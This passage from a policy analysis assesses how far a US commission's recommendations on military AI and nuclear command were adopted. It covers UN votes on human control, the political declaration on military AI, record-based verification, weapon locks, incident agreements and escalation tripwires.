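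The five nuclear-weapon states last met in New York in the week of October 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports the meeting, citing diplomats who asked not to be named. France, which chaired the process, had announced in April that the agenda would include ways to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons, the test-ban treaty and future talks on strategic stability. AI could fit under the first or last of these, but France did not mention it, and none of the five governments has described the discussions.

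A dispute over nuclear testing was using up much of the available goodwill. American officials accused China of a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. On October 8, a US assistant secretary of state repeated the charge and renewed an older accusation against Russia at a public event that several diplomatic observers called "confrontational." Disagreement over whether a past explosion happened will make it harder for delegates to accept promises about software that nobody can inspect.

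The wider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did no better. Its 2026 review conference ended on May 22 without an agreed outcome, although the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. The 2022 conference had also failed to agree. The members therefore did not jointly adopt the wording of the three-power paper on human control at either conference.

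Perry World House nevertheless thinks that AI may be one of the more promising subjects for reducing nuclear risk. Its researchers argue that public worry about AI has created political momentum that traditional arms control lacks, and that militaries absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. They add that commercial standards for testing AI are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programs. The argument about standards works best for systems built from commercial models and applies less well to launch systems like Perimeter, where secrecy is the main obstacle and AI may play no part.

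### A vote at the United Nations

Mexico raised the subject in the UN General Assembly in 2025. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies ensuring that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons," and invites them to report voluntarily on how they apply those policies. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

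The General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents, listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, included six of the nine nuclear-armed states.

| State | Published position on who decides | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, with a human in the loop | Against |
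| Britain | Human control and involvement | Against |
| France | Human control and involvement | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision | Did not oppose |
| Russia | The president | Against |
| India | Civilian political leaders | Did not oppose |
| Pakistan | A council chaired by the prime minister | Did not oppose |
| Israel | None; it does not confirm having nuclear weapons | Against |
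| North Korea | Its leader, with an "automatic" strike if command is in danger | Against |

Three governments that had promised human control thus voted against a resolution demanding it. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate did not discuss the AI text when explaining US votes to the Assembly's disarmament committee. The delegate blamed China and Russia for the lack of progress on disarmament, saying they had "not engaged in meaningful arms control," and referred to a joint statement by the United States, Britain and France for their views on other nuclear resolutions.

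The resolution's wording suggests some likely objections. The Assembly demanded human control over whole command systems, whereas the three allies had promised human involvement in critical actions, which leaves more room for automatic sensors and data processing. The resolution also treats human control as a temporary measure until nuclear weapons are abolished, and it would have governments discuss their command arrangements in international meetings. A state could object to all of these provisions and still sincerely intend to keep people in charge.

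The Trump administration also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the United States had supported a year earlier. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation objected more broadly to this resolution because it saw a risk of "creating a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. The Assembly passed the resolution by 167 votes to 5. France and Britain did not oppose it, so their objection to the nuclear resolution was probably specific to nuclear weapons.

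Some friendlier governments also had doubts. Switzerland voted for the nuclear resolution but told the committee that the text took no account of what human control means specifically for nuclear weapons and could have given more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt thought the sponsors had already given up much of their original ambition in order to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back."

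The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. On December 4, 2026, a smaller group, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, repeated the demand that all nuclear-armed states keep those weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

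### The four states outside the treaty

The Commission wanted the United States to press Britain, France and "other states," meaning India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, for commitments. None of these last four appears in the General Assembly's list of statements on human control. Resolution 80/23 may not fully address them either, because it asks "nuclear-weapon States" to publish their policies, and in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that term means only the five recognized powers.

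India's doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorize nuclear retaliation. Pakistan leaves the decision to its National Command Authority, a council of civilian and military leaders. Like the American handbook, these rules assign the decision to people but do not exclude machines. The two countries share a border and fought for several days in May 2025, when India struck deep inside Pakistan. Because missiles would take so little time to fly between them, they would have a stronger motive than the United States to automate their warning systems. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise to control them.

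North Korea's stated position is the most worrying. A law adopted in September 2022 provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. This may mean that officers have standing orders to fire, which would be closer to the advance permission that Cold War presidents gave American commanders than to a computer with launch authority, but the law is ambiguous. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, also has a motive for automatic retaliation that the Commission admitted a political agreement could not remove. He has reason to fear both a strike aimed at him and officers who might not obey after his death.

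### Was there a pressure campaign?

The United States invited Russia to make the commitment but did not organize the campaign of condemnation that the Commission had proposed. Neither Sullivan's suggestion in 2023 nor the State Department's invitation in May 2024 came with an announced penalty for refusing.

That campaign was to go ahead only if neither Russia nor China agreed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The condition no longer held once Xi affirmed such control in November 2024. Before then, Washington had condemned Russia for invading Ukraine, making nuclear threats and suspending New START. Condemning it for not making this commitment as well would probably have changed little.

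The General Assembly's resolution then offered an easy way to isolate Russia. It named the four recognized nuclear powers that had made a statement, every one except Russia, and more than a hundred governments supported it. The United States gave up that chance by voting no alongside Russia. The Trump administration repeated the rule five months later, so the vote did not mean that Washington had abandoned it.

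| What the Commission asked for | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia | Three meetings, with no public sign that AI came up | Not taken up |
| Seek a Russian promise of human authorization | Invitations in 2023 and 2024, but no promise | Attempted |
| Seek promises from the other nuclear states | Britain and France joined the United States in 2022; none noted from the remaining four | Partly adopted |
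| Condemn Russia and China if neither agreed | No campaign | Not taken up |

The grade for the Russian dialogue is the least certain, because the delegations met in private and an official could still reveal that they discussed AI in 2021. A more lenient grader might also excuse the outcome, since the war ended the talks before the working groups had much time. But the two governments had seven months between the Geneva summit and the last meeting, and the Commission had asked only for talks rather than a treaty.

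## What happened to the proposals on standards, verification and proliferation?

The Commission's other three recommendations did not depend on Russia or China. The United States could work out with its allies how to build and test AI weapons. It could also fund research at its own laboratories on how to verify compliance with future agreements on these weapons and how to stop the weapons from spreading. For the talks with Russia and China, the Commission also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft and limits on escalation built into the software. The work with allies progressed much further than the rest.

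### Standards with allies

The commissioners wanted common "standards of practice" because a badly designed or misused AI weapon could behave unpredictably. They suggested building on existing documents, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the five ethical principles for AI it adopted in 2020, and the 11 guiding principles that governments agreed at UN talks in 2019. They also wanted American officials to use the consultations to encourage allies to modernize their forces, and to warn them that joining a ban on autonomous weapons would make it harder to fight alongside the United States.

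In October 2021, seven months after the final report, NATO defense ministers adopted six principles for military AI. They resemble the Pentagon's five (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) but add lawfulness. In February 2023, a NATO review board began developing a certification standard to turn the principles into practical checks. Such a standard is closer than the principles to what the Commission meant by standards of practice.

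That same month, the State Department launched the political declaration on military AI, and it published a revised version in November without the nuclear clause. Governments that endorse the declaration accept ten nonbinding measures. Among other things, they should:

- test military AI rigorously for its defined uses, throughout its working life;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons;
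- train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits and guard against automation bias;
- be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior.

These measures address the Commission's concern about systems that fail to perform as intended, but they do much less about two countries' systems reacting to each other or about the speed of combat.

Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the measures one by one in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop them. The measure on bias comes from the Pentagon's 2020 principles, and the senior reviews in the Pentagon's directive are an example of the oversight the declaration's drafters had in mind. The declaration calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing, which Steene and Jenks take to mean stricter testing where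 a failure would do more harm. But it sets no minimum, so each government decides how much testing is enough.

Thirty-two governments had endorsed the declaration by November 1, 2023, and 54 had done so by the following March, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At the plenary meeting, the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Most major US allies had signed, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China was "notably absent," Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, and Russia did not sign either. The Commission had asked only for an agreement with allies, but it was most worried about poorly tested Russian and Chinese weapons.

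The United States has since lost interest in this kind of diplomacy. In December 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting a similar one a year earlier (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). In its *Explanation of vote* against the separate resolution on military AI, it still welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN," which would include the declaration and the summits on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. But at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse the final document. About a third of the countries attending endorsed it, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

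In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn described the United States as "stepping back from leadership." They suggested that the summits might take over some of the training and practical help "previously done" under the declaration, which implies that this work had slowed or stopped. The declaration's current status is unclear.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. He also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Allies could adopt these methods, but he did not order anyone to develop them with allies.

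The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with "associated guidance." That guidance appears to include the White House framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from nuclear decisions. If so, the framework no longer binds agencies, although the Trump administration had restated the rule in its May 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

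The allies are also becoming more divided over a treaty, as the Commission feared. In September 2025, 42 governments, including France, Germany and Italy, said they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not say whether it should be binding. Belgium, another NATO member, was among seven countries that proposed negotiations at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026. The United States opposed binding rules and wanted five years to develop voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

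ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Løvold (2026), who works for a group that favors a treaty, wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that both Russia and the United States had gradually weakened the text.

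The recommendation on standards is *partly adopted*. The United States and its allies agreed on common principles, and more governments joined than the Commission had asked for, but the principles are too general for an engineer to judge whether a weapon meets them. The Commission's influence is doubtful. The Pentagon had already started an AI forum with allied militaries in September 2020, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) traced the motive for the declaration to the UN expert meetings on autonomous weapons.

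### Weapons that keep records

In the patrol boat example, South could require an officer's approval before its boats fire, then drop the requirement with a software update. The boats would look the same, so a North inspector would have to read the software to detect the change. The inspector would also learn what the sensors look for, how close a target must come before a boat reacts and which signals it ignores. North could use that information to get past the boats or fool them. South could also load a different version after the inspector left, so the inspection would not prove much for long.

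The Commission suggested checking what weapons had done instead of how they work. A weapon would produce "authenticatable records of operation," and other countries could check samples if they suspected a violation. The commissioners did not design such a system, but ordinary cryptography shows how one might work:

1. Each time a South boat fires, it records the time, the target, the sensor data and the officer who gave approval.
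2. A sealed device on the boat turns this entry into a *hash*, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the entry produces a different hash, and nobody can work out the entry from its hash.
3. The device combines each hash with the one before it, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain.
4. Every night, South sends North the latest combined hash and nothing else.
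5. If North suspects that a boat fired without approval on May 3, it asks for that entry. South hands it over with the hashes that link it to the one it sent that night, and inspectors check that they match.

North would learn about one engagement and almost nothing about the others. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann had proposed a similar system in 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

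Inspectors could also choose entries at random. Suppose South's boats fire without approval in 5 percent of engagements, and the records show it. If North checks *n* entries, its chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 51 percent for 14 entries and 95 percent for 60. In the invented example about nuclear promises, a 50 percent chance of getting caught was enough to make cheating a bad choice.

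The hashes prove only that nobody has changed the records since South sent them. South could program its boats to enter an officer's name automatically, or keep a few boats with no recording device. To prevent this, North would need to trust the sealed devices and know how many boats South has. South would worry that a device North had approved might be spying on it. Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a similar problem, and the Energy Department has long paid for research on how to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. But a boat's software can change overnight, unlike a warhead's physical properties, which stay much the same.

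Much recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the largest civilian models. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent ways to check how a country trains and uses such models, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. Whistleblowers would also be useful for checking weapons, but most of the other methods would not transfer easily. An inspector can find a data center with thousands of chips and return to it, but a patrol boat carries a small computer and spends its time at sea.

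The US government has shown more interest in using AI to verify other agreements than in checking AI weapons themselves. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the US delegation told the UN that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements," but did not discuss how to verify AI weapons. The political declaration calls for auditable AI, but Steene and Jenks explain that this means auditable by a country's own defense personnel. The testing methods that Trump ordered in June 2026 are supposed to cover "conformity verification," presumably checking that a system meets its requirements. They might eventually help, because a government has little hope of convincing others about its weapons if it cannot verify them itself.

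The grade for the verification recommendation is *not taken up*, but this is provisional because small laboratory projects can escape public notice and some of this work would be secret. The outcome weakens the American case against a treaty. The Commission rejected a ban partly because nobody could verify it, and asked the Pentagon and the Energy Department to work on the problem. Unless they do that work, the objection will remain.

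### A lock for autonomous weapons

The commissioners had little hope of stopping people from building crude autonomous weapons out of commercial drones and publicly available software. They left that problem to intelligence agencies and the police. For more sophisticated weapons, they wanted the Pentagon and the Energy Department to fund research on built-in features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming them. The United States might then share the technology, even with Russia and China.

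The model was the *permissive action link* (PAL), a lock on a nuclear weapon. Around 1960, the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, some of them lightly guarded, and members of Congress feared that someone might seize and use one. President Kennedy ordered locks for them in 1962. A PAL prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code held by higher commanders, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The Commission wrote that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Sharing it with a rival made sense because the locks made Soviet weapons less likely to go off without an order and no more destructive.

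In an endnote, the commissioners doubted that AI has an equivalent, meaning something that would make unauthorized or accidental escalation less likely without also making the weapon much better at fighting. Suppose American engineers found a way to stop South's boats from mistaking a drifting boat for an attacker. The same improvement would help the boats recognize real attackers, so giving it to a rival would strengthen the rival's navy. Most ways of making AI more reliable have this problem.

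The doubt applies less to unauthorized use. A code that an operator must enter before a drone can fire does not improve the drone's aim, so sharing it would cost the United States little. But this kind of lock has other weaknesses:

- Someone who captures the drone might copy its software onto another machine and remove the lock. A thief would find it much harder to rebuild a nuclear weapon.
- Entering a code takes time, which commanders may not accept for a weapon that they bought for its speed.
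- If headquarters can lock a weapon remotely, an enemy will look for a way to do the same.

The Trump administration is worried about the last of these. In the June 2026 memorandum, the president told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable or secretly modify an AI system that US forces depend on. The Commission also wanted protection against secret changes, but the president's instruction would forbid a manufacturer from keeping a remote off switch, which might be the easiest way to disable a stolen weapon.

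Two other American measures protect secrets more than they prevent misuse, and neither gives other countries locks for their own weapons. Before the Commission existed, the Pentagon had a policy of protecting weapons against tampering, so that an enemy who captured one could not easily copy it. Trump ordered agencies to help AI companies guard against theft, including distillation, which means training a copy of a model on the original's answers.

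In the first version of the political declaration, the State Department asked governments to discuss how the measures should apply to their exports of military AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The department dropped this passage from the November 2023 text. Proliferation came up again in May 2025, when 96 states attended UN consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Bruun and colleagues write that many participants welcomed the chance to discuss the spread of these weapons to armed groups, because the long-running talks in Geneva focus on the laws of war.

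The recommendation on proliferation is also provisionally *not taken up*. The Commission may have asked for something that doesn't exist, as its endnote suggests, but research could still have shown whether a lock against unauthorized use was practical.

### Rules of the road for machines

The commissioners hoped that the talks with Russia and China might lead to an "international autonomous incidents agreement," and cited a January 2021 paper on confidence-building measures by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and dangerous maneuvers between their navies. The two navies agreed to:

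- keep well clear of each other to avoid collisions;
- refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships;
- use agreed signals to announce their intentions;
- meet every year to review how the rules were working.

The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons, and neither side had to reveal any secrets. Each could see for itself whether the other was following the rules.

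A version for autonomous craft could work the same way. In the patrol boat example, the trouble began when a South boat turned a targeting radar on a North boat that had drifted too close. If the two countries had agreed never to do this, the North boat would have had no reason to jam the radar. They could also require each boat to signal whether a person was controlling it, and name an officer whom the other side could call about a boat that was behaving strangely.

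Some rules would be harder to write for machines. The 1972 agreement set no fixed distance for keeping clear. It left that to captains, who could use their judgment and might lose their commands if they got it wrong. Programmers would have to turn "well clear" into a number. If the number were 500 meters, North could repeatedly send boats that close to South's, forcing them to retreat, and gradually take over the reef without breaking a rule. The two sides would need regular meetings to deal with such tricks. The US-Soviet annual reviews served that purpose.

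No such agreement appears in public accounts of American talks with Russia or China since 2021, so this idea counts as *not taken up*. The memorandum on crisis prevention that the US and Chinese militaries plan to sign could include one, but its announced terms do not mention autonomous craft. The separate US-China channel for AI incidents seems to concern advanced models. In 2014 the US and Chinese militaries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and extending those rules to uncrewed craft may be easier than negotiating a new agreement.

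### Tripwires

The Commission also suggested that the United States, Russia and China agree on "automated escalation tripwires," which would stop software from escalating in certain situations without a human decision. Its only example was nuclear use.

Suppose North and South agree that after any automated weapon fires near the reef, no other automated weapon in the area may fire until an officer releases it, unless something is about to hit that weapon. In the original example, a South boat fired, and a North battery on shore hit the place the shot came from, right beside a crewed coast guard ship. The table shows how the rule might change what happens after the first shot.

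| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Both countries follow the rule | The battery waits. A North officer sees the coast guard ship and holds fire. |
| Only South follows the rule | The battery fires as before. |
| The battery's sensors wrongly show the South missile heading for the battery | The self-defense exception applies, and the battery fires. |
| Jamming cuts the battery off from its officer | The battery stays silent, even if a real attack is under way. |
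| South fires a first shot on purpose | North's weapons pause, and South uses the pause to attack. |

The exception for missiles that are "about to hit" is the hardest part of the rule to get right. Without it, neither country would accept the rule, because its weapons would have to hold fire while missiles flew at them. But the software that decides whether a missile is about to hit may be the same software whose mistakes the rule is meant to contain. The rule also wouldn't prevent the first shot. It may still be worth having, since it would stop the chain reaction in the ordinary case, where nobody is cheating and the sensors work.

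The United States already had something similar for its own weapons. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, if an autonomous weapon cannot complete an attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. This keeps a single weapon within its orders, but does not stop two countries' weapons from triggering responses from each other while both follow their orders. The off switch in the political declaration has the same gap, because it is for systems that show unintended behavior, and every boat at the reef did what its designers intended.

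In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use, which a nuclear tripwire would enforce, but they did not agree to build one. Support for the idea now comes mainly from outside government, including from the director of the Arms Control Association. As a joint measure for the three countries, it is *not taken up*.
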